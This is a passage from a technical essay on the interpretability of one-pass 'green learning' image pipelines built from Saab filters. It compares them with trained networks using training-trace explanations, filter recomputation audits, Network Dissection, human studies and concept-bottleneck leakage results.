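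Saab filters are computed without labels, so they would be identical if the labels recorded glasses or hats. An inspector who knows exactly how the filters were derived therefore can't tell from that whether the model relies on lips.

Pfahler and Morik (2022), in *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process*, turn the constant change of weights during training into the explanation. A trained weight matrix is the sum of all the updates that training made to it, so a layer's response to an input is also a sum, with one term per training step:

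$$W h = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta^{(t)} h$$

Here $h$ is the input to the layer and $\Delta^{(t)}$ is the update at step $t$. If a weight received updates of 0.5 from a truck, −0.2 from a frog and 0.4 from another truck, an incoming value of 10 produces a response of $5 - 2 + 4 = 7$, and most of it comes from trucks. (Strictly, the starting weights belong in the sum as well. The paper leaves them out, which may matter in layers that training changes little.)

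Pfahler and Morik applied this method to a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10. For one picture of a truck, the most influential training images in the 13th layer were trucks from various angles, while cars had a large influence in the 10th. For the 14th layer, the method sometimes returned a confusing mixture of classes, which they traced to large updates early in training. On a second task, involving networks of proteins, the method showed that most layers treated all the classes alike. They suspected that the model didn't need its depth, so they trained one with a single graph layer. It reached 71% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for the deep model.

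The method has considerable drawbacks. An ordinary batch mixes classes, and one can't tell which image caused the update, so Pfahler and Morik trained on batches from a single class, which required modifying the network's normalisation. The picture classifier takes up 129 megabytes, but the record of its 11,685 updates takes up 1.5 terabytes. Keeping the record made training take more than five times as long, and each explanation takes ten minutes to produce. The method also doesn't cover transformers, which leaves out today's language models.

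For a Saab filter the corresponding account needs no record at all. If $\mathbf{a}$ is a filter, $\lambda$ the variance along it, and $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_n$ the AC parts of the training patches, then the definition of an eigenvector gives

$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{p=1}^{n} (\mathbf{x}_p \cdot \mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{x}_p$$

Every filter is a weighted sum of training patches, and the clearest advantage of computing weights instead of training them is that anyone with the data can calculate each patch's share exactly. This may be of limited use, since MNIST has 47 million patches and the shares only show which of them vary most in the filter's direction. Pfahler and Morik's sum is messier, but it connects a response to labelled examples.

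### Recomputing the filters as a check

The same property makes one-pass filters easy to audit. An inspector who has the training images and knows the patch size can compute the covariance matrix $C$ and check whether each filter in the delivered model satisfies

$$C\mathbf{a} = \lambda\mathbf{a}$$

With variances of 2 and 1.9 and a covariance of 0.1, the correct first filter is $(0.85, 0.53)$. Multiplying it by the covariance matrix gives about $(1.75, 1.08)$, which is 2.06 times the filter, so the filter passes the check. The inspector can then compute the first-stage responses and use them to check the second stage in the same way. The check will usually reveal if someone has altered a filter or fitted it to data other than what they declared.

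The inspector has to allow for flipped signs and be careful where variances are close. For example, multiplying the wrong filter $(1, 0)$ by the covariance matrix gives $(2, 0.1)$, which is only 3 degrees from the filter's own direction, although the filter is 32 degrees from the correct one. In such cases it makes more sense to compare the planes that pairs of filters span.

A trained network has no comparable test. Successful training ends with an error gradient close to zero for many different seeds, so a small gradient can't show that a set of weights came from a particular run. Trained weights also roughly satisfy Radhakrishnan and colleagues' formula, but a correlation of 0.85 is far too weak to confirm which run produced them.

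The alternative is to repeat the training, for which the inspector needs the code, the data, the starting weights and the order of the batches. Even these may not be enough, because computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the outcome. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s together first and then adding 100 gives 101. Chips that work in parallel don't always add in the same order, and small differences can grow over thousands of updates.

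A record like Pfahler and Morik's would allow a check that takes less computation. The inspector could rebuild the weights as they stood before a given step, feed in the batch, and see whether the resulting update matches the recorded one to within rounding error. Testing 100 of the 11,685 steps at random would take less than 1% of the training computation. If a developer had falsified 5% of the steps, the chance of missing all of them would be about 0.6%. If only one step were falsified, the inspector would miss it more than 99% of the time. So an inspector can verify ordinary training only if the developer planned for it and stored the record, but can check a Saab filter years later from the images alone.

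Recomputing the filters doesn't verify the whole pipeline. For the 2018 design, the inspector would also need the cluster assignments or the seed that produced them. Checking a classifier that relies on random search requires its seed too. Recomputation also doesn't test the quality of the data, because if a filter responds to a watermark in the images, recomputing it from the same data produces the same filter.

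## Whether the intermediate quantities mean anything to a person

Recomputing a Saab filter confirms where it came from, but a reader of the pipeline's intermediate results also needs to know what they measure. That is usually clear for the first stage but much harder to say for later stages.

### First-stage filters

Anyone can print a 5-by-5 filter as a small picture. The first Saab filter is a uniform square. The next few are typically bright on one side and dark on the other, or have a stripe across the middle, and later ones have finer stripes and checkerboards. Kuo and colleagues call the filters for handwritten digits stroke patterns, which seems like a fair description.

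Backpropagation produces similar filters in the first layer. *Image Classification with A Deep Network Model based on Compressive Sensing* (2014) shows the filters of *PCANet* (2014), an older one-pass pipeline that also relies on principal component analysis, beside those of a conventional network. Both were fitted to MNIST, and both sets of filters contain edges and blobs. *Visualizing and Improving Scattering Networks* (2017) finds that the first-order features of a scattering network, whose filters are fixed wavelets, look quite similar to AlexNet's first-layer filters. So a readable first stage isn't evidence that either approach is more interpretable.

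### Weighted sums of weighted sums

*PCANet*, like green learning, builds its second stage by running principal component analysis again on the outputs of the first. To see what happens to the meaning, take the column filter $\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1)$, which measures left-right contrast in a 2-by-2 patch. Suppose that a second-stage filter takes four of these contrasts, arranged in a square, and gives them the weights $\tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$. Contrasts of 3, 1, 1 and 3 produce

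$$\tfrac12(3 - 1 - 1 + 3) = 2$$

But contrasts of 4, 0, 0 and 0 also produce 2, and so do 5, 1, 1 and 1. The response can therefore be the same for a pair of edges in opposite corners as for a single edge in one corner. The best description in words is "left-right contrast at the top left and bottom right, minus left-right contrast at the top right and bottom left", which is accurate but isn't something people look for in a digit. A third-stage filter adds up several such quantities with a new set of weights.

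Max pooling makes the second-stage filter even harder to interpret. Without it, the filter would be equivalent to one larger pattern of pixels, which a person could print and look at. Because the program keeps only the largest response in each block, the equivalent pattern depends on which position supplied that response. That position changes from image to image, so no single picture describes the filter.

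When a feature's definition doesn't make clear what it responds to, people tend to fall back on the methods they use for ordinary networks. *Visualizing and Improving Scattering Networks* does this even though its filters are fully defined without data. To find out what the second-order features respond to, it records the nine strongest activations of each and projects them back to pixels. Some turn out to be plain edges, where both wavelets had the same orientation. Others combine very different orientations, such as 15 and 105 degrees. Few people could picture the result from the definition "a wavelet at 15 degrees followed by one at 105", although that definition is complete.

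### Deer's horns and ships' masts

Kuo's group has tried to show directly that such features are meaningful. *Visualization, Discriminability and Applications of Interpretable Saak Features* (Manimaran, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2019) used the Saak transform, the predecessor of Saab that pairs each filter with its negative, on STL-10, a set of 96-by-96-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The paper displayed first-stage response maps beside three photographs from each class. The maps are bright at a deer's ears and horns, a horse's legs, a car's wheels, and the stern and mast of a ship. For dogs, monkeys and trucks, the whole body is bright.

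These pictures are weaker evidence than they look. The filters that Manimaran and colleagues tested are at most five pixels wide, so a first-stage filter can't cover a pair of horns or a mast. It presumably responds to some edge or colour contrast that horns have in those photographs. They also "carefully selected" a filter for each class. A 3-by-3 colour patch has 27 directions to choose from, each with its negative, so it would be surprising if none of them responded in roughly the right place.

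Manimaran and colleagues do rely less on hand-picking when they score each filter by how well its responses separate the classes. The best-scoring filter highlights the stern and mast on ships but not the corresponding parts of other objects. For a photograph of a bird, the maps that highlight the beak and the body score better than one that highlights a leaf. But these are only a handful of examples, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to identify what a filter responds to or produce comparable maps for a network trained by backpropagation.

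### One cat filter or many responses

Kuo and colleagues use AlexNet's cat-face filter as an illustration, a single deep unit that is easy to name. Their own design would usually spread the same pattern over many responses along orthogonal axes.

A small case shows the difference. Suppose that, on three such axes, a cat's face has the responses $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and a car's wheel has $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$. A strong response on the first axis could mean either of them, so neither name fits it. A trained network can have a filter that points straight along $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. It gives 1 for the cat and

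$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0 + 0 \times 0.6 = 0.48$$

for the wheel, so "cat face" is a reasonable label. The network can have a wheel filter as well, because nothing requires its filters to be at right angles.

The one-pass pipeline preserves the information in the cat filter's response, since a later step can compute the same value by adding 0.6 times the first response to 0.8 times the second. But then the nameable quantity is in the classifier, and it exists only if the classifier happens to form that sum. Kuo and colleagues list the trade-off in a table, where trained representations are sparse and redundant and their own are neither, and present it as a difference in signal processing. A person trying to name the parts is better off with a sparse and redundant representation, because it allows one filter per pattern even when there are more patterns than pixels.

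### How much one number reveals about the digit

Kuo and colleagues also compared the two versions of LeNet-5 on MNIST, one dimension at a time. They divided each dimension's values into intervals, predicted the most common digit in each interval, and computed the cross-entropy, an error score that is lower for better predictions. They did this for the 375 dimensions after the second convolutional layer, the 120 and 84 dimensions of the next two layers, and the ten outputs. They left out the first layer because a 5-by-5 patch contains very little information about the digit.

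After the second convolutional layer, the one-pass dimensions have higher cross-entropy than the trained ones, so each is less informative about the digit. Kuo and colleagues attribute this to computing the filters without labels. In the next two layers, the one-pass scores are much flatter. The trained network has a few favoured dimensions that separate the digits well and many that don't, whereas the one-pass network spreads its discriminating power more evenly. (They show this only as curves, for one architecture and one dataset.)

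An inspector can start with the favoured dimensions, but has no such short list when 120 dimensions are roughly equal. Some of that evenness is probably built in, since each of the 120 has the same kind of target, membership in one cluster of one digit.

However, a dimension can be informative without being nameable, or nameable without being informative. A perfect detector for sevens with a crossbar would be easy to name. But if those sevens made up one of 120 equal clusters, the detector would single out fewer than 1% of the images and score about 3.29 bits on the entropy scale of the feature test, barely better than the 3.32 of a useless feature. Average brightness is also easy to understand but does little to identify a digit. Kuo and colleagues' comparison therefore doesn't measure meaning, which requires comparing the units with things people have names for.

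### Counting the units that match a concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, did this for networks trained by backpropagation. They assembled a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel, ranging from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each unit, their program finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, marks the regions above it, and compares them with the regions where each concept appears:

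$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both regions}}{\text{pixels in either region}}$$

If a unit marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 300, and 40 pixels belong to both, the score is $40/360$, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its best score is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because an overlap of 16 pixels would be enough in the example, even though 84 of the 100 marked pixels would be off the lamps. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

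In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) used human raters to check the automatic labels for units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. People could agree on a description for a larger share of units in the fifth layer (194 of 256) than in the first (57 of 96). Of those 194 units, 114 were object detectors. The automatic labels were less reliable than the human ones, with raters accepting 71% of them in the fifth layer and only 37% in the first.

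In the experiment most relevant to green learning, Bau and colleagues multiplied the 256 units of the fifth layer by a random rotation, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. The rotation did not remove any information. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this by retraining the later layers, which reached 51.7% accuracy on the rotated units and 51.9% on the originals.

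So a change of axes can turn mostly nameable quantities into mostly unnameable ones, even though the information stays the same. Principal component analysis produces orthogonal axes that capture as much variance as possible, whether or not people have words for them. This is a reason to doubt that deep Saab responses have names, but it doesn't prove that they lack them, because principal components aren't random axes and those at the first stage are fairly easy to name.

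The result also complicates the finding of Guth and colleagues that networks from different seeds often agree after a rotation. If a rotation can remove most of the units' names, an explanation of one network's units may not apply to another's, even when both networks contain the same information. The total number of detectors seems steadier, since Bau and colleagues found similar numbers when they retrained AlexNet from three other random starts.

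They also examined networks trained without human labels, for example to put the pieces of a picture in the right order. These had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour. Bau and colleagues suggest that a network's units come to represent the concepts its task requires. Saab filters are computed only to describe variation in the pixels, so if this is right, they should represent textures and edges rather than objects.

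This can be tested, because Network Dissection uses only a forward pass and would work on a one-pass pipeline. One could count the detectors among the third-stage Saab channels, rotate the channels at random, and count again. If the count fell sharply, principal component analysis would have found special axes after all. Neither Kuo and colleagues nor Manimaran and colleagues report such a test. A brief search found no one applying Network Dissection, or the tests with people described next, to PCANet or scattering features, but it didn't look separately for Saab.

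### Asking people what a unit responds to

A list of 1,197 concepts will miss some that people would recognise. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked people instead of using a list. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study covered 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

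Participants were right about 80% of the time for every network. The newest and most accurate networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. For most of the networks, a unit's depth didn't predict how well people understood it. The study skipped the first convolutional layers because people can interpret those by looking at the filters, so it covers only the layers where a one-pass pipeline would still need to be shown to be more interpretable.

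The 80% came from an easy version of the task, in which the two new images were the most extreme in the dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply for both networks they tested. People had learned what activates a unit most, but they understood the rest of its behavior poorly. Synthetic images, which a program adjusts until they activate the unit strongly, helped less than photographs and were almost useless in the harder version. This may be partly because of how the images were generated. *VITAL* (2025) reports, from a study with 58 participants, that a better method of generating synthetic images makes them considerably easier to understand.

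Even the easy figure is too high. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task but replaced the nine strongly activating images with ones that activate the unit moderately, which carry almost no information about it. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently because people can rule out an answer by seeing what the unit *doesn't* respond to. ResNet-50 led in the original study, by 83% to 80%, but it comes second when accuracy is measured from these baselines.

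Colin and colleagues therefore designed tasks that participants can't solve by eliminating a wrong answer. In one, participants click on the part of a new photograph where they expect the feature to be active, and a chance score is 50. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words, and a program measures how similar different people's descriptions are. The features came from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. The results below cover six networks and come from 377 participants.

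| Network | What it learned from | Clicking score | Agreement of descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they understood worst. This is a good reason to be wary of response maps that merely look convincing, including those of horns and masts. In the table, networks trained on class labels also had the most understandable features. This loosely fits Bau and colleagues' finding about labels, although Colin and colleagues attribute the gap to large-scale pretraining in general.

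Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined regions tended to have features that were easier to understand (a rank correlation of 0.91 with the clicking score), though six networks is a small sample. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar pattern among individual neurons and found nothing reliable, so it may hold for network averages but not for single neurons.

### Training layer by layer, in many steps

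All the networks in these human tests learned end to end. In green learning, by contrast, no error signal passes back from the output, and the program computes each stage only once. Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm shares only the first property. Each layer has its own objective and receives no signal from later layers, but the program still adjusts its weights in many small steps. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) explains that the method in effect fits a series of networks with one hidden layer each. If people could name what its units represent, local training could explain that, but a formula that sets the weights in one pass could not.

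Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, claim that a version of the Forward-Forward algorithm produces intermediate quantities that mean something to a person. Training aims to make each layer's "goodness", the average of its squared activations, high when the program combines two pictures from the same broad category, such as two breeds of dog, and low when the pictures come from different categories. Activations of 2, 0, 1 and 1 have a goodness of $(4+0+1+1)/4 = 1.5$. Each category also has its own group of neurons, which processes only that category during training.

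Tang and colleagues trained three such layers on the output of CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions. They describe a first-layer neuron for eggnog, a second-layer neuron for things that fasten or link (chains, knots, padlocks, necklaces), and a third-layer neuron for water in the background, whatever is in front of it. To measure whether each neuron has a single meaning, they took the 20 images that activate it most. A language model captioned the images and proposed one concept to explain them, and two language models then judged whether each caption contained the concept. On average over 430 neurons, one judge found the concept in 82.9% of the captions and the other in 82.4%.

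Those scores are high, but Tang and colleagues had first selected neurons whose top images already resembled one another. The score is also based only on those top images, so a neuron could get a perfect score for "an animal outdoors" while responding weakly to thousands of other animals outdoors. Giving each category its own neurons determines part of what they mean in advance, though that wouldn't explain the neuron for water.

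Tang and colleagues compare their method with backpropagation only on classification accuracy, in separate networks trained from scratch, so the comparison doesn't show which method produces neurons that are easier to interpret. On CIFAR-10, backpropagation reached 87.9% and their method 75.8%. They report no single-meaning score for neurons trained by backpropagation or for the neurons of CLIP, which was itself trained end to end. A fairer comparison would train the same three layers by backpropagation, with the same separate groups for each category, and score neurons chosen at random from both versions.

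## Whether training stages separately keeps their intermediate output meaningful

A fair test of separate training compares models that differ only in how they were trained and whose intermediate layer has a meaning fixed in advance. Concept bottleneck models can meet both conditions because their intermediate layer represents named concepts, and designers can train the stages before and after it separately or together.

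Researchers had built such models for faces and animals by 2009. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea for modern networks and compared ways to train them. One of the paper's models grades arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another identifies 200 species of bird from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black.

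### Three training schemes

Let $x$ be the photograph, $c$ its true attributes and $y$ the species. The first stage $g$ predicts the attributes and the second stage $f$ predicts the species. $L_C$ and $L_Y$ measure their errors, summed over the training photographs. Independent training fits each stage to the truth:

$$\min_g \sum L_C(g(x), c), \qquad \min_f \sum L_Y(f(c), y)$$

The second stage learns from the true attributes, as if from a field guide, and receives the first stage's predictions only when the finished model is in use. Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way and freezes it, then fits $f$ to what $g$ actually produces, mistakes included:

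$$\min_f \sum L_Y(f(g(x)), y)$$

Green learning also works in this order. Joint training fits both stages at once:

$$\min_{f,g} \sum \left[ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c) \right]$$

Here backpropagation carries the error in the species prediction back into the first stage, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to errors in the attributes. With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary end-to-end training. All three schemes use backpropagation within each stage.

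The table gives the errors Koh and colleagues found. The X-ray columns show typical errors, with the arthritis grade on a scale from 0 to 3. The last row is for a network trained end to end without concepts. Its concept errors show how well a linear formula could recover the concepts from its layers after training.

| Training | Arthritis grade | Clinical signs | Species wrong | Attributes wrong |
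|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| End to end, no concepts | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

Joint training looks harmless on these figures, because the jointly trained model predicts the concepts about as well as the separately trained one and is better at identifying birds.

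The schemes differ more when someone corrects the concepts by hand. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who replaces predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting two clinical signs reduced the error in the arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model was the most accurate. It also gained the most from corrections on the birds, though this may be partly because the other two models used unbounded scores there, for which Koh and colleagues had to improvise a "true" value. In a joint X-ray model with $\lambda$ reduced from 1 to 0.01, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly worse, which is hard to explain if the model's intermediate values represent only clinical signs.

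### A wing colour that also signals the species

Suppose that half of the photographs show crows and half show male blackbirds, and that the only concept is "black wings". Both species have black wings, so a second stage given the true value identifies the species correctly only 50% of the time. Suppose instead that the first stage gives every crow a score of 0.7 and every blackbird 0.6. Both scores are above 0.5, so the wing colour is correct for every bird. But the second stage can also identify every species correctly by using a threshold of 0.65.

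This is concept leakage, where a concept's predicted value carries information that isn't part of the concept. Anyone who inspected this model would wrongly conclude that black wings distinguish crows from blackbirds. Correcting the value by hand also causes an error. If an expert sees 0.6 for a blackbird and enters 1 to confirm that its wings are black, the value crosses the threshold and the model's answer changes to "crow".

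Joint training rewards this. With the usual error measure for classification, guessing between two species gives an error of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 per photograph. Scores of 0.7 and 0.6 instead of 1 give an average error of 0.43, but at $\lambda = 0.01$, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, this adds only 0.004 to the total. A high $\lambda$ doesn't remove the incentive, because scores of 0.99 and 0.98 would serve the same purpose with much less error.

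Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by training X-ray models with only one of the ten clinical signs. For the tenth sign, a predictor given the sign's true value had an error of 0.80, the independent model 0.79 and the sequential model 0.75. The joint model's error was only 0.44, close to its 0.42 with all ten signs. So a number labelled as one clinical sign contained most of the joint model's information about the knee.

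Margeloiu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the two separately trained models perform about as well as the true concept. However, the sequential model had a lower error than the true concept for nine of the ten signs, by 0.02 to 0.09, and tied on the other. A predicted sign shouldn't be a better guide to the arthritis grade than the sign itself unless the prediction contains extra information.

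Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. Whether training was joint or independent, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. They suspect that the mapping methods may be part of the cause. The labels may be another part, and training the stages separately can't fix them. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so anything that reveals the species also predicts the wing pattern.

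### Leakage without joint training

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that information also leaks through the concepts when the stages are trained sequentially. They used MNIST digits to predict whether a digit is odd or even, with two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and removed every four and five from the data. They trained the first stage on the concepts without any information about the task, and froze it before training the second. The true value of both concepts was always "no", which can't help predict whether a digit is odd or even, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

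The reason is that a concept score also reflects how closely an image resembles a four, so the scores rank the images. Here the ranking roughly followed the first principal component of the pixels (a correlation of −0.72), and that component alone predicts with 86% accuracy whether a digit is odd or even.

Predicted concept scores can help a model classify images even when the concepts are meaningless. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues defined each concept as whether a randomly weighted sum of an image's pixels fell below a random threshold. With 100 such concepts, the predicted scores gave 92% accuracy at telling odd digits from even ones, compared with 99% for a network that used the pixels directly. Even the plain yes-or-no values gave 78%, where guessing would give 50%.

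Making the concepts uncorrelated doesn't solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, a method from Rudin's group that aligns concepts with uncorrelated directions inside a network. They could still predict each of three concepts from any of the directions. Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, as $x$ and $x^2$ do when $x$ is distributed symmetrically around zero.

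### Measuring leakage and removing it

Leakage is easy to miss because it leaves the concept predictions accurate. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it with mutual information, $I$, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Their score for leakage from the task into concept $i$ is

$$CTL_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

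where $\hat{c}_i$ is the predicted concept, $c_i$ the true one and $H(y)$ the entropy of the label. For the crows and blackbirds, $H(y)$ is 1 bit. The true wing colour reveals 0 bits about the species and the score reveals 1, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. A second measure does the same for what concepts reveal about each other.

Parisini and colleagues trained two joint models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with $\lambda = 0.1$ and one with $\lambda = 0.01$. Both predicted every concept and label correctly. But when the researchers replaced all predicted concepts with the true ones, the $\lambda = 0.01$ model fell 67 percentage points short of what a second stage trained on true concepts could achieve, while the $\lambda = 0.1$ model had no shortfall. Leakage scores distinguished the two models before this replacement. Across eight datasets, the task leakage score correlated with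 this kind of shortfall at 0.49 to 0.84.

They found more leakage when $\lambda$ was low, when important concepts were missing, and when the second stage was too simple for the task. One example they give is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its "tumour grade" score. A doctor who corrected the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread as well.

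A simple remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before passing it on. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back to about 50% on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the label. Parisini and colleagues treat models with both rounded concepts and independent training as free of leakage by construction. Their leakage score counts only the information that predictions add to the true concept values, so this is consistent with the 78% from random yes-or-no concepts, where the true values themselves carried the information. Mistakes in rounded predictions can still carry extra information, but an independently trained second stage can't have learned to exploit them because its training data didn't include them.

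As another remedy, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes adding a component that predicts each internal value from the true concept. The component can't predict from "black wings" alone whether the value will be 0.6 or 0.7, so training can discourage that variation.

A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found almost no leakage in one of them, because that design predicts the label from the image and bypasses the concepts. (The comparison used a single seed.)

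### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 attributes, an independent model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a joint model with the same attributes and 500 extra unnamed values identified 73.3%.

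Such a model ordinarily hardly responds to corrections, because the second stage can rely on the unnamed values. Espinosa Zarlenga made it respond well by adding a term to the training objective that measures the error in predicting the species after every concept has been replaced by its true value. On average, 4.3 of the five values this model weighted most heavily for each species were also among the independent model's top five, about the same overlap as between two independent models with different seeds. Without the extra term, the overlap was 2.0.

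This is good evidence that a model can respond sensibly to corrections without separate training. The claim that the leaky model is no less interpretable is weaker. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But if the second stage receives only the concepts, they account for all its predictions, including its many mistakes. In the leaky model, 26 points of accuracy presumably depend on information that nobody has named.

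### A map of the retina

De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, used separate stages on a realistic medical task. Their system, which DeepMind developed with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, reads three-dimensional scans of the retina. One network labels each point of the scan as one of 15 classes, which cover healthy tissue, signs of disease and flaws in the image. It learned from 877 scans. People had outlined the tissues on about three of each scan's 128 slices. A second network uses the resulting map to recommend how urgently the patient should see a specialist. The training was sequential, because the second network learned from the first network's maps of 14,884 scans.

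A clinician can look through the map slice by slice and see the volume of each tissue. The system has five copies of the first network, and their maps differ visibly where the scan is ambiguous. Each point gets only one label, so the maps can't leak extra information through small differences between values, such as 0.6 versus 0.7. However, the second network could still have learned from typical mistakes in the maps.

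The system made the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 patients, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists working from the same scans. A network trained end to end from scan to referral also had an error rate of 5.5%, so using the readable map did not reduce accuracy. These error rates don't show whether a clinician who looks at the map catches more of the wrong referrals.

De Fauw and colleagues also tested a scanner from another manufacturer, whose images look different. At first, 46.6% of referrals were wrong. They then retrained the first network with 152 additional outlined scans from the new machine and left the second network unchanged. Wrong referrals fell to 4 in 116 patients, or 3.4%.

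### How much of this applies to green learning

These studies all concern neural networks with named concepts. The responses of a Saab filter bank are unnamed, so they have no true values to be compared with, and a leakage score would be undefined. However, green learning avoids the main cause of leakage in joint models because it computes its filters without labels.

Mahinpei and colleagues' results suggest, though, that the Saab responses may carry information about the labels anyway. Their random concepts are thresholds on weighted sums of pixels. A first-stage Saab response is also a weighted sum of pixels, and the feature test applies a threshold to it. If meaningless sums can predict whether a digit is odd or even, a good score on the feature test is not evidence that a feature stands for anything.

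The comparison is closer for the least-squares normal transform, which does use labels. If its "loop detector" for 0, 6, 8 and 9 tends to give 0.9 for 8s and 0.7 for 6s, the boosted trees can split at 0.8 to tell an 8 from a 6. That would be leakage under sequential training. Mahinpei and colleagues' explanation only requires the scores to be continuous, so it should apply however the weights were found, including by least squares instead of backpropagation.

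Rounding all 511 features to 0 or 1 before fitting the trees would easily test whether the trees rely on finer differences in the features' values. Correct yes-or-no values would be enough to identify every digit, since no two digits belong to exactly the same groups. A large drop in accuracy would therefore suggest that the trees use those differences, although rounding would also discard useful information about uncertain cases.

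The retinal system also benefits from intermediate labels with fixed meanings, which separate training alone doesn't provide. "Fluid" means the same thing on either scanner, so De Fauw and colleagues could retrain the first network to produce the same kind of map and keep the second network. A Saab filter has no predefined output to match, so refitting it to the new scanner's images may mean refitting the trees as well.

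## Whether a single decision can be traced through the pipeline

A clinician who doubts one of the retinal system's referrals can look at the tissue map behind it. A green-learning pipeline has no map with named parts, but everything it computes has a formula, and its designers argue that a person can use these formulas to trace any decision back to the data. *GreenPhase* calls its earthquake model "fully traceable", so the model is a good test of this claim.

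### One earthquake pick

An earthquake sends out fast P waves and slower S waves. To locate the earthquake, seismologists "pick" the moment each kind of wave reaches a station. The model picks these times automatically. Its input is one minute of ground motion recorded in three directions at 100 samples a second, or three rows of 6,000 numbers.

The program first filters out very low and very high frequencies, drops the minus signs, and scales the recording to run from 0 to 1. An inspector can plot the result and see what was lost, such as whether the ground first moved up or down. The program then averages neighbouring samples to make three shorter versions of 1,500, 750 and 375 samples. It starts with the shortest, in which each sample covers 0.16 seconds.

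The program takes a window of about five seconds at each of the 375 positions, with 16 samples on either side. Its Saab filters cover eight samples in all three directions, or 24 numbers, and fit at seven overlapping places in the window. This gives up to $7 \times 24 = 168$ responses. The program also computes a "window energy", the difference between the average squared amplitude before and after the centre. An inspector can interpret that number directly, because it is far from zero when the strength of the shaking suddenly changes. The filters' average-amplitude responses are just as clear. The other responses mean little until the inspector plots the filters.

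The relevant feature test selects the most useful features. An inspector can read the list and the scores, but the list is the same for every recording, so an inspector can't use it to explain why the model picked a given moment.

Next, the least-squares normal transform combines groups of selected features into new ones. Take one row of four amplitudes, $(0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.7)$. The DC filter gives 0.7, and an AC filter $\tfrac12(-1,-1,1,1)$ gives 0.5. If a generated feature adds 0.2 times the first response to 0.8 times the second, its value is 0.54. It is also a single weighted sum of the four amplitudes, with the weights

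$$0.2 \cdot \tfrac12(1,1,1,1) + 0.8 \cdot \tfrac12(-1,-1,1,1) = (-0.3, -0.3, 0.5, 0.5)$$

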